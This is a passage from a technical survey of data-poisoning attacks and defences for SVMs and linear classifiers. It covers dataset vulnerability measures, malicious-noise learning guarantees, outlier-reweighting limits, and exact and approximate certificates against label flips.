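This is the 2017 bound U(θ) evaluated at the clean classifier, with 1 + Size in place of the worst feasible loss. It holds whenever the classifier's boundary passes through F. Well-separated classes with little spread tend to have a small clean loss, and a small feasible set limits the second term.

### Seven datasets at 3% poison

The paper ran the influence, KKT, repaired minimax and model-targeted attacks against undefended SVMs at ε = 0.03 and kept the most damaging result for each dataset. Filtered Enron is the Enron dataset without the 3% of emails closest to the clean classifier's decision boundary.

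| Dataset | Clean error | Added error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The two ratios separate the resistant datasets from the vulnerable ones, but clean error does not. Filtered Enron, for example, has the lowest clean error but loses the most accuracy. The ratios are less reliable for finer comparisons. Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST 4–9 but loses more accuracy, and only Sep/Size puts them in the right order. The sample is also small, with only seven datasets, including three digit pairs and two versions of Enron.

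Adult fits the pattern only because the paper computes the ratios on test points that the clean classifier labels correctly. On all test points, Adult's Sep/SD falls to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although poisoning adds ten times as much error on Enron as on Adult. Excluding the misclassified points is reasonable when predicting added error, since they were already wrong before poisoning. The exclusion makes little difference on the other datasets.

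The Dogfish figure, about 9 points in the paper's text, also needs careful reading because the attacker knew the test photographs. The strongest attack raised the error on them to 31.8%, but the error on the clean training photographs reached only 6.5%. Adding two photographs was enough to produce a test error of 9.5%. The attack had overfitted to the test set, so the paper took both sets into account. The 2017 analysis assumed that this gap between training and test loss was small.

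Low added error shows only that a dataset resists these four attacks. The paper also minimised the 2017 upper bound for two datasets without a filter. The minimised bound was 20.1% for MNIST 1–7, where the best attack reached 3.6%, and 34.9% for Dogfish, where it reached 8.7%. Attacks can also improve a great deal. At ε = 0.03, Lu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on the ten digits by 11.3 points with clipped pixels, compared with 2.8 points for an earlier attack.

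### Changing one property at a time

To test whether the three quantities cause the differences between datasets or only correlate with them, the paper altered MNIST 1–7 directly. Letting poisoned pixels range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 enlarged the feasible set without changing the clean data. Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the added error rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points. This is good evidence that the size of the feasible set matters.

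In another experiment, the researchers replaced images far from the boundary with repeated copies of images near it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the added error rose to 8.1 points. Sep/Size also fell, to 0.12, but doubling the pixel range had produced the same Sep/Size with an added error of only 3.6 points. The lower Sep/SD therefore probably caused most of the increase beyond 3.6 points.

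Sphere and slab filters shrink the feasible set. On Enron, they raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still added 25.6 points of error. Sep/SD stayed at 1.18, which suggests that filtering cannot make up for classes that overlap so much along the classifier's direction.

Better features can improve both Sep/SD and Sep/Size. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks of different quality. Added error fell as the ratios rose, with a correlation of −0.98 for each. When the networks' training data contained no trucks or ships, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

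The measures do not predict which dataset is more resistant when the learners differ. The paper extended them to neural networks and compared a deep network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a simpler network on MNIST. Both ratios were higher for CIFAR-10, which should have meant more resistance, but the attack of Lu and colleagues raised error by 13.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 on MNIST.

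Later work also found that vulnerability depends on more than the amount of poison, though it measured different things. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped labels in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The damage varied with the dataset and the type of model, and linear SVMs and logistic regression were among the most sensitive. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that vulnerability also varies within a single dataset. Using only information from clean training, they could sort test examples by how easily an attacker can change the model's predictions on them.

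## When hinge-loss training itself withstands corruption, 2009 to 2026

Learning theorists look for conditions on clean data under which training withstands any attack of a given size, rather than measuring one dataset. In their standard model, malicious noise, each example the learner requests is clean with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary instead supplies any point with any label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the state of the learning algorithm. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its classifier has an error rate of at most α on clean data.

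The 2017 certificate takes one clean dataset and one fixed filter and returns a number for that dataset, whereas a malicious-noise guarantee covers every distribution that meets its conditions. The guarantee bounds the error on new clean data directly, and the learner doesn't need a clean dataset to benefit from it. But it applies to a real dataset only if someone can show that the conditions hold, and its constants are often too small to be useful in practice.

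### Two limits on the tolerable noise

Kearns and Li's limit of α/(1+α) can be derived from two candidate classifiers that disagree only in a region containing a share q of the clean data. Correctly labeled clean examples from that region arrive at rate (1−η)q. If the adversary sends examples from the same region with the opposite label at the same rate, the learner sees both labels equally often and cannot tell which classifier is right. The adversary can do this if (1−η)q is at most η, so a learner that picks one of the two classifiers risks an error of η/(1−η). Setting this equal to α gives η = α/(1+α).

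Efficient algorithms took decades to come close. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, recounts the progress for data from log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. These distributions, which include the normal and the exponential, have a single peak and tails that shrink at least exponentially. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio tolerated noise rates of about α³/log²(d/α), where d is the number of dimensions and α is the target error. For a target error of 1%, α³ is one in a million. Awasthi, Balcan and Long raised the rate to a constant multiple of α in 2017. In each round, their algorithm takes points near the current boundary, reduces the weight of outliers and minimises a hinge loss.

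Those results allow clean points to lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Other work assumes a separation γ, meaning that some unit vector u satisfies y⟨u,x⟩ ≥ γ for every clean point, and that no point has norm greater than 1. Long and Servedio showed in 2011 that, under this assumption alone, minimising a convex loss cannot tolerate a corruption rate above a constant multiple of αγ.

A small example shows where the factor γ comes from. Let 90% of the clean points have yx = (0, 1) and 10% have yx = (0.1, 0). The direction (1, 1) separates them with γ ≈ 0.07. The adversary places its points at yx = (−1, 0). Each clean point in the smaller group pulls the first weight up with strength 0.1, and each dirty point pulls it down with strength 1. Once η exceeds 1%, the first weight turns negative and the learner misclassifies the whole smaller group. The general limit of Kearns and Li for a 10%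 error is 9.1%, so the hinge loss fails at about a ninth of that rate.

### Dense bands

The smaller group in the example is vulnerable because making the first weight negative does not increase the loss on the other 90% of the clean points. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, turns this observation into a condition on the data.

For a unit vector v, the band of half-width τ around a labelled point (x, y) contains every (x′, y′) for which y′⟨v,x′⟩ is within τ of y⟨v,x⟩. Talwar calls it a pancake, since it is thin in the direction v and unbounded in all others. The band is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean points. The dense-band condition requires that, for every direction v, all but a fraction α of the clean points have a ρ-dense band with τ at most γ/2.

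Under this condition, minimising the hinge loss with the cap ‖θ‖ ≤ 1/γ gives an error of at most α on clean data, provided that

η/(1−η) < 0.87 γρ.

With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the learner can tolerate a noise rate of about 4.1%. The target error α enters only through the share of points whose bands may be sparse and does not appear in the inequality, so the error can be far smaller than η.

### The argument at the optimum

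The proof uses the balance of pulls on the trained classifier θ̂. As before, a point pulls θ in the direction yx if its margin is below 1 and has no pull if its margin is above 1. Let N be the total number of points and v the direction of θ̂. Suppose θ̂ misclassifies a clean point whose band along v is dense.

1. The misclassified point has y⟨v,x⟩ ≤ 0, so for every clean point in its band this value is at most γ/2. Since ‖θ̂‖ is at most 1/γ, those points have margins of at most 1/2, and each of them pulls at full strength.
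2. Each of these points pulls at least γ along the true direction u, because of the separation. The band contains at least ρ(1−η)N clean points, so together they pull at least γρ(1−η)N.
3. No clean point outside the band pulls against u.
4. The ηN dirty points have length at most 1, so they pull against u with a total strength of at most ηN.

If θ̂ is shorter than the cap, the total pull at the optimum must be zero. But these four steps leave a positive pull along u whenever η/(1−η) is below γρ. This is a contradiction, so θ̂ cannot misclassify the point.

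If θ̂ has reached the cap, the total pull may be nonzero as long as it points along θ̂, where the cap prevents further movement. The proof then replaces u with u′, the direction of the part of u that is perpendicular to θ̂. The total pull along u′ must be zero. (The angle between θ̂ and u is less than 90 degrees, because the total pull points along θ̂ and has a positive component along u.)

The clean points in the band still pull at least 0.87γ along u′, which gives the constant. Any other clean point with a negative component along u′ must have a component along v greater than γ, so its margin is above 1 and it has no pull. The dirty points can again contribute at most ηN, and the contradiction follows as before.

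This argument does not depend on the size of the loss. The 2017 certificate can be very loose because it bounds the error through the loss. In the earlier one-dimensional game, the certificate's upper bound on the error was 90%, while comparing the pulls showed that no attack could do any harm.

Talwar also notes that the proof needs dense bands only along the direction that training returns. A learner with a small clean validation set could therefore check the condition for one trained classifier, which is much easier than checking every direction.

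### When bands are dense

Suppose the clean points come from a few log-concave clusters with a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in every direction. Along any direction, all but a fraction α of a cluster lies within roughly log(1/α)/√d of its centre. A band a few times that wide around any of those points contains at least half the cluster. With k clusters of equal size, ρ is then about 1/(2k). Since the half-width cannot exceed γ/2, the separation γ must be at least a constant times log(1/α)/√d.

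If the separation is no larger than this requirement, the tolerated noise rate shrinks like 1/√d as the dimension d grows, because step 4 allows all the dirty points to pull in the same direction at full length.

An adversary who can only flip labels cannot arrange this. The dirty points come from the clean clusters, and in high dimensions they point in many different directions, so their pulls largely cancel. If the cluster centres are close to the origin, m flipped points sum to a vector of length roughly m/√d instead of m. The factor 1/√d now appears on both sides of the comparison, and Talwar proves that ordinary hinge-loss training tolerates a constant rate of flipped labels. The proof needs a number of examples proportional to d, so it does not cover kernel SVMs. In the experiments of 2012 and 2015, label flips often damaged kernel SVMs more than linear ones.

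### Limiting the variance in every direction

Dirty points that all pull the same way leave a trace. If 1% of the points have length 1 and lie along one direction, they add 0.01 to the average squared projection in that direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a clean cluster with variance 1/d around the origin contributes only 0.0001. Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, uses this to reduce the adversary's influence before training:

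1. Discard extremely long points.
2. Find a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1 for every point, so that the weights sum to at least (1−ξ)N and the weighted average of ⟨w,xᵢ⟩² is at most σ̄² for every unit vector w.
3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss Σ qᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨θ,xᵢ⟩) subject to ‖θ‖ ≤ 1/γ.

Here ξ is twice an assumed upper limit on the noise rate, and σ̄² = 2(1/d + r²), where r is the greatest distance of a cluster centre from the origin. Finding the weights doesn't require knowing which points are dirty. Suitable weights exist with high probability, because giving every clean point weight 1 and every dirty point weight 0 then satisfies the requirements. Step 2 can be solved in polynomial time because the requirements are linear in the weights and a singular value decomposition finds, among infinitely many directions, the one that exceeds its limit most.

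The weights limit the dirty pull through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In any direction w, with sums over the dirty points,

Σ qᵢ|⟨w,xᵢ⟩| ≤ √(ξN) × √(Σ qᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩²) ≤ σ̄√ξ N.

With σ̄ = 0.02 and a dirty share of 1%, the pull falls from as much as 0.01N to at most 0.002N. The procedure can remove only a limited amount of weight, so the clean points keep most of their influence, and a ρ-dense band keeps a total weight of at least (ρ − 2ξ)N.

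In Talwar's argument, the clean pull is now about γρN and the dirty pull is about σ̄√η N. If γ and σ̄ both shrink like 1/√d, the dimension cancels when the two pulls are compared, and the tolerable noise rate is a constant proportional to ρ².

### The theorem and its constants

Shen proves that the procedure returns a classifier with error at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ, under these conditions:

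- Some unit vector separates all the clean points with γ ≥ 16 log(2/α)/√d.
- The clean inputs come from at most 64 equally large log-concave clusters, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction and a centre within 2γ of the origin.
- The noise rate η is at most 2⁻³².
- The learner draws 2¹⁷ d log⁴(8d/(αδ)) examples.

This was the first efficient algorithm to tolerate a malicious noise rate that does not depend on the target error, the separation or the dimension. That rate, 2⁻³², is only about one example in 4.3 billion. The last inequality in the proof, 1/256 ≥ 64√η, holds for rates up to 2⁻²⁸, or about one in 268 million. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants.

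The other conditions are also far from ordinary data. For a target error of 1%, the first requires every clean point to be at least 85 cluster standard deviations from the boundary. If each class were a single cluster, the class means would be at least 170 standard deviations apart. The highest comparable ratio among the seven datasets in the previous section was 9.65, and Enron's was 1.18. With d = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the theorem also requires about 230 trillion examples, of which the adversary may control about 54,000. The theorem proves that constant tolerance is possible in principle, but its guarantee is not useful for an actual spam filter.

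### Why variance limits stall at √η

The constant is small largely because of the square root in σ̄√ξ. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, shows how an adversary can reach this square root. If the clean data have standard deviation 1 along some direction and η = 10⁻⁴, the adversary places its points 1/√η = 100 standard deviations out. They add 10⁻⁴ × 100² = 1 to the average square, which doubles it. Shen's limit leaves room for about that much, so the dirty points can keep their full weight. Their total pull is 10⁻⁴ × 100 = 0.01 per example, which is √η. Points farther out would exceed the variance limit, and points closer in would pull less.

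The average fourth power reveals the attack immediately. The dirty points add 10⁻⁴ × 100⁴ = 10,000 to it, whereas a normal distribution with variance 1 has a fourth moment of 3. Li therefore generalises step 2 to limit the average of ⟨w,xᵢ⟩²ᵗ for a chosen whole number t. Hölder's inequality then replaces Cauchy–Schwarz, and the dirty pull is at most

C t σ̄ η^(1−1/(2t)) N

for some constant C. Shen's method is the case t = 1. The next table leaves out the factor Ct and measures pull per example in units of σ̄. Its last column gives the noise rate at which the dirty pull reaches 0.001.

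| Power limited | Dirty pull at η = 0.0001 | Noise rate for a pull of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |
| No limit on t | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Most of the gain comes from moving from squares to fourth powers. After that, the factor Ct reduces the improvement, and the running time grows like N raised to a multiple of t. Checking a limit on fourth powers in every direction is also harder than checking a variance. The algorithm therefore requires a sum-of-squares certificate, which proves that the average never exceeds the limit by writing the limit minus the average as a sum of squared polynomials. Whatever the power, the tolerated rate stays below ρ/4, which is about 0.1% in Shen's setting with 64 clusters, where the proof uses ρ = 1/256.

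### How far the moment barriers reach

The attack at 100 standard deviations shows that the variance limits allow bad weights, but a better program might still find good ones. To rule this out, Li hides the dirty points among clean ones. Clean points in two small clusters, at distance σ/√η on either side of the origin, make up a fraction of about 2η of the data, and the adversary adds its ηN points in the same places. A program given only the points' positions has to treat them all alike. If it can remove at most 2ηN points, then on average at least a third of the dirty weight remains, with a pull of at least σ√η N/3.

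This lower bound applies to the dirty pull that remains, not to the error of the trained classifier. Shen's theorem also doesn't cover this construction, because it requires each cluster to contain at least 1/64 of the clean data, and the clusters here contain a share of about η.

Li's further claim that a limit on fourth powers would defeat the same attack doesn't follow. The distant clean clusters raise the clean data's fourth moment to about 2σ⁴/η. A limit that the clean data satisfy would not single out the dirty points, and a stricter one would force the learner to discard the clean points beside them, which takes more than the permitted 2ηN removals. Higher powers help when the number of clusters is fixed, because a clean cluster then cannot be both tiny and far away.

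A second barrier concerns the factor log(1/α) in the required separation, which Shen calls "less natural". Suppose a learner must prove that a band is not empty, using only the low-order moments of the clean data. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 has 2.1% of its mass between 2 and 3. A fair coin flip between −1 and 1 has the same mean and variance but no mass in that band, so these two moments can't prove the band is non-empty. Adding the third and fourth moments doesn't help, because the values −√3, 0 and √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, match all four and also miss the band. The farther out a band lies, the more moments the proof needs.

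Li concludes that a learner could improve accuracy by using more moments, and so more computation, instead of requiring greater separation. This is doubtful, because bands far from the mean are almost empty. A band that extends one standard deviation either side of a point four standard deviations from the mean contains 0.13% of a normal distribution, so using more moments cannot prove that it contains a constant share. Talwar's argument needs wider bands for such points, and wider bands require more separation.

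Both barriers apply to algorithms that use only low-order moments of the clean data and compute their weights once. They don't cover algorithms that use other features of the data or that repeat the weighting near a moving boundary, as Awasthi and colleagues do. Li leaves open whether repeating the weighting avoids the barriers.

### A limit for every algorithm

Li also proves a limit for all algorithms, using the balanced labels that explain the limit of Kearns and Li. When the clean data have a separation, each log-concave cluster must lie entirely on one side of the boundary, because its support is convex and would otherwise cross the empty gap. Two candidate classifiers can then disagree only on whole clusters. With k equal clusters, any disagreement covers at least 1/k of the data, and the adversary can balance the labels there only if η is at least 1/(k+1).

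This explains how Shen's theorem can guarantee an arbitrarily small error at a fixed noise rate without contradicting Kearns and Li. With 64 clusters, the adversary needs a noise rate of at least 1/65, or 1.5%, to make two candidates indistinguishable. At that rate, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 1/128. The highest tolerable rate for this setting is therefore between one in a few hundred million and one in 65.

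Shen asks whether an efficient algorithm could tolerate corruption rates close to one half. Under the theorem's conditions, none can once there are two clusters, because the adversary can balance the labels of one cluster at η = 1/3.

### Filtering by gradients

Weights are not the only way to limit the dirty pull. Shen suggests a filter that repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance and discards the points that stand out along it, but leaves the analysis to others. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) had already applied a filter of this type to gradients in *Sever*. Their method repeats four steps:

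1. Train on the remaining data.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the trained classifier and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Discard the points with the largest squared components in that direction.

For the hinge loss, this means comparing points by how they would change the current classifier, whereas a sphere filter uses only their positions. This method guarantees that the size of the clean loss's gradient at the end is at most a multiple of √η. As in Shen's method, the square root arises because the method limits only a variance.

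In a spam classification experiment, corrupting 1% of the training data raised the test error from 3% to 7.4% with Sever, and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with the other defences tested. These figures come from particular attacks, so the worst-case error could be higher. Li counts Sever among the works that founded the study of efficient algorithms for robust statistics in high dimensions.

### The hardness of exact outlier removal

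Sever removes suspicious points greedily, and Shen's method assigns fractional weights. Ding, Yang and Huang (2021) show in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* that finding instead the exact set of points whose removal leaves the best SVM is NP-complete, even for a very simple machine, the one-class SVM with a hard margin. That machine separates a single set of points from the origin with the widest possible gap, and in the version with outliers it may first discard a given number of points.

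If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can approximate the optimum within every chosen factor 1 + c in time polynomial in both the size of the data and 1/c. Shen's polynomial-time guarantee is compatible with this result because the algorithm never identifies the outliers exactly and the guarantee assumes well-behaved clean data, while the hardness proof concerns the worst case.

The hardness result depends only on P ≠ NP, which is still open, and not on stronger assumptions such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

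## Exact certificates and label-flip games, 2022 to 2026

The 2017 certificate bounds test error through training loss, so the bound can be loose. Computing an exact certificate requires solving the bilevel problem and scoring each attack by the retrained classifier's predictions on test points. Recent papers do this mainly for attackers who can only flip labels, because the number of possible attacks is then finite, though usually very large.

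### Turning training into on/off choices

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, replace the learner's training with its optimality conditions, as Mei and Zhu did, but then solve the resulting problem exactly. In the notation used earlier, a trained SVM is θ = C Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ, with C = 1/(λN). If the attacker changes the labels to ỹᵢ, the margin of training point i under a kernel K is

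mᵢ = C ỹᵢ Σⱼ sⱼỹⱼK(xᵢ,xⱼ).

The optimality conditions sort the points into three groups, and two on/off variables per point, pᵢ and qᵢ, record the group:

- pᵢ = 1: the margin is at least 1 and sᵢ = 0;
- qᵢ = 1: the margin is at most 1 and sᵢ = 1;
- both are 0: the margin is exactly 1 and sᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1.

Four linear inequalities enforce this:

mᵢ ≤ 1 + Mpᵢ, sᵢ ≤ 1 − pᵢ, mᵢ ≥ 1 − Mqᵢ, sᵢ ≥ qᵢ

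M is a constant large enough that Mpᵢ or Mqᵢ removes the limit on the margin when the variable is on.

The margin still contains products of unknowns, such as sⱼỹⱼ. Because a label is either 1 or −1, linear inequalities can express such a product z without any error:

−s ≤ z ≤ s and s − (1 − ỹ) ≤ z ≤ (1 + ỹ) − s

For example, if s = 0.3 and ỹ = −1, the first pair puts z between −0.3 and 0.3 and the second puts it between −1.7 and −0.3, so only z = −0.3 satisfies both. The same technique handles the remaining product with ỹᵢ.

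The result is a mixed-integer linear program with three binary variables per training point, one of which represents the label. The attacker minimises the score of a test point, with the sign chosen so that the original score is positive. If the minimum is still positive, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction. If it is negative, the solution gives a set of flips that changes it.

A solver starts by letting the on/off variables take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program and a bound on the true minimum. It then splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1, bounds each case, and drops any that cannot beat the best attack found so far. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of training points.

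### Wide networks as kernel machines

This encoding works with any SVM kernel. Sabanayagam and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how similarly a network's output at each would respond to small changes in its weights, averaged over random starting weights. An infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer behaves like an SVM with this kernel, so an exact certificate for the SVM is also exact for the network. With high probability, the outputs of a network of finite width w differ from the SVM's by an amount of order (ln w)/√w. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier paper from 2024, used the same kernel to certify robustness to poisoned features, but its certificates were not exact.

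The experiments classify the nodes of graphs, where labels are scarce. On the two largest classes of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the learner had 20 labelled papers. The most robust graph network had a certified accuracy of 79.1% for one label flip, meaning that 79.1% of its test predictions were correct and would stay the same whichever single training label was flipped. A network that ignored the citations had a certified accuracy of only 22.7%.

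These figures are for a targeted attack, where the attacker can choose different flips for each test point. An indiscriminate attacker has to choose one set of flips for the whole test set. For this case, Sabanayagam and colleagues add one binary variable per test point and maximise the number of changed predictions. With four flips, the attacker could change any single prediction, but no set of four flips could change 60% or more of the predictions at once for any of the networks shown.

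The collective certificates also revealed a plateau, whose cause is unknown. Going from one flip to two lowered the share of safe predictions by over 25 percentage points for two of the networks, while going from four to five lowered it by only 0.8 points.

With 20 labels, brute force would also have worked, since there are only 6,196 ways to flip at most four of them. The encoding is more useful with more labels, but *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) puts its practical limit at a few hundred training points.

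### A penalty strong enough to remove the inner problem

Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the integer program by choosing a strong penalty. Suppose that for every training point i,

Σⱼ |K(xᵢ,xⱼ)| ≤ λN.

No margin can then exceed 1, whatever the labels, so every sᵢ can be 1. The learner's response to the attack is now known in advance, and the score of a test point t is proportional to a simple vote:

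Σ ỹᵢK(xᵢ,t)

Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term, so the attack that needs the fewest flips starts with the largest supporting terms and continues until the sum changes sign. If the terms are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, they sum to 8. One flip can lower the sum to 2 at most, and a second can lower it to −4, so the prediction is safe against one flip but not two. Sorting the terms takes so little computation that the method works on full image datasets.

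With several classes, finding the fewest label flips that produce one particular wrong class is NP-hard, but finding the fewest that produce any wrong class is easy. For the easy problem, the attacker only has to make some other class rank above the original one, because the prediction changes even if a third class ranks highest.

On CIFAR-10, the method certified some predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. The learner used features from a network trained without labels, so an attacker who flips labels cannot affect them. The strong penalty reduces accuracy somewhat, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that it remains competitive. In Koh and colleagues' Enron experiments, a stronger penalty often helped the attacker, but that attacker also chose the features. Here, a flip can change the vote by at most twice the size of one existing term.

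The same paper improves an older kind of certificate, for a method that splits the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. The usual analysis assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. If ten classifiers vote 9 to 1 and ties go to the current winner, the attacker has to change five votes, so the standard certificate covers four flips. If each of the nine classifiers takes 40 flips to change, the attacker needs 200, and the certificate can cover 199. When some classifiers take more flips to change than others, dynamic programming finds the combination of votes that the attacker can change with the fewest flips.

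In one CIFAR-10 experiment, which used a squared loss instead of the hinge, splitting the training data into ten parts gave a median guarantee of 219 label flips, while splitting it into 1,000 parts gave 173. In several other experiments, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the ensemble of models trained on separate parts.

### Encoding every training step

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* encodes the steps of gradient descent instead of the optimality conditions. For each training point at each step, a binary variable indicates whether the margin is below 1, in which case the point contributes to the gradient. Further constraints compute the next θ from these contributions, and a final set counts the test errors. Because the attacker may alter the features while θ also varies, the program contains products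 of continuous unknowns. This makes it quadratic and harder to solve than the SVM encoding.

In return, it covers altered features, replaced points and learners that stop before reaching the minimum. Each certificate holds for one starting point and one fixed order of the training data.

The experiments all use linear models, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads per problem:

| Dataset | Training points | Test points | Features | Attack |
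|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 80 | 20 | 4 | Replace 8 points |
| Halfmoons (synthetic) | 100 | 40 | 9 | Flip labels |
| Diabetes (regression) | 320 | 89 | 10 | Shift 50 target values by up to 0.5 |

On Halfmoons, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack for up to five flips. For six or more, it ran out of time but still produced an attack and an upper bound on the damage. These are similar to the pair of bounds from the 2017 algorithm, except that they concern test error.

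Five flips is only slightly beyond the reach of brute force. There are about 3.9 million ways to flip four of 100 labels and 75 million ways to flip five. For budgets of up to about four flips, a search that retrains the model on every candidate is enough to prove that an attack is the worst possible.

On the diabetes data, the worst attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. An analysis based on the optimality conditions would miss this effect, because it assumes that training reaches the minimum.

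### Bounding every classifier that training could reach

For larger models, researchers give up exactness. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues compute a region that contains every set of parameters the learner could have after each training step, whatever the attacker does within the budget. If every classifier in the final region gives a test point the same label, the prediction is safe. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe prediction, but it can fail to certify safe ones.

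The simplest kind of region is an interval for each weight. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and train on ten emails with yx = 1, one of which the attacker may relabel before training. Each training step adds half the emails' average contribution to the weight. An email with its original label contributes 1 until the weight reaches 1, then 0. A relabeled email contributes −1 at every step.

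| Step | Weights that training can reach | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 or 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 or 1.2 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 or 1.15 | 0.7 to 2 |
| 19 | 1 or 1.3 | −0.05 to 9.5 |

The interval is tight until it includes a weight of 1. After that, the calculation has to allow for a weight of 0.8 together with unflipped emails that no longer affect the weight, a combination that never occurs. The errors accumulate, and by step 19 the interval includes negative weights, which would misclassify every email, even though the attack does no harm.

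Sosnin and colleagues also bound the steps with linear and mixed-integer programs, which give tighter regions but take more computation. The regions can still grow from step to step, because each calculation starts from the previous region rather than from the actual training runs that led there.

In every setting of the mixed-integer study, the existing relaxed methods were so loose that they certified an accuracy of 0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since these methods were designed for larger datasets, where each poisoned point has less influence. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that an earlier version of the interval approach gave useless bounds after a few steps, especially with many classes, and that their own method certified much more on CIFAR-10.

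Bose and colleagues, whose attacker adapts to an SVM as it learns from a stream of examples, avoid following the steps one by one. Choose any function V of θ, and suppose that for every θ and every permitted poisoned point,

loss(θ) + expected V(next θ) − V(θ) ≤ c.

Averaging over many steps cancels all the V terms except the first and last, as happened with the distances in the regret proof, so the long-run average loss is at most c. This loss is the hinge loss on clean data, so the bound excludes loss on poisoned points.

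The method searches for a good V among quadratic functions only and lets the hinge's on/off variables take fractional values, which makes the search convex. In tests on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the stream poisoned, the losses caused by three simple attacks always stayed below the certified bounds.

### How many labels separate one prediction from another

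*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who wants a particular label for one test point and knows only that the learner uses a linear classifier. It defines robustness as the fewest training labels the attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and assigns the desired label to the test point. In one case, flipping two training labels was enough for a linear classifier to label a handwritten 0 as a 4.

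Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in a network:

- Each node becomes a training point labelled −1, with a 1 in its own coordinate.
- Each link becomes a training point labelled +1, with a 1 in the coordinates of its two nodes and in one extra coordinate.
- The test point has a 1 only in the extra coordinate, and the attacker wants the label −1.

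The extra coordinate's weight must then be negative. A link's point can keep its label only if one of its nodes has a positive weight, and a positive weight flips that node's label. Flipping a link's label instead of one of its nodes' labels never reduces the number of flips, so the attack with the fewest flips amounts to a smallest vertex cover.

The paper therefore computes a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, it splits the training data into parts, solves an integer program for each and adds up the results. The sum cannot exceed the true value, because each part may use its own classifier, while a real attack needs one classifier for all of them. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test point with the desired label, trains a classifier and counts the original labels that this classifier gets wrong.

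These are averages over test points for five of the 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a learner trained on the data with the upper bound's flips gave the desired label:

| Dataset | Training labels | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
| Film-review sentiment, word features | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
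| Emotion, network features | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The average lower bound was below one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for most test points in those datasets.

Even a high lower bound would not certify an SVM, because an SVM does not have to fit every label. Suppose a classifier with one weight and no offset is trained on 100 emails at x = 1, 51 labelled spam and 49 labelled legitimate. The attacker needs a negative weight to have a test email at x = 2 labelled legitimate, and a negative weight disagrees with 51 training labels. The robustness is therefore 51, but an SVM follows the majority label, so two flips reverse its prediction.

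The experiments support this. On the film reviews, an earlier method by Yang, Xu and Yu, which is given the learner's loss, needed 67 flips on average and obtained the desired label 61% of the time. The digits also show the reverse problem, in which several classifiers may fit the flipped labels and the learner may choose one that does not give the desired label.

### Training against an attacker who flips labels

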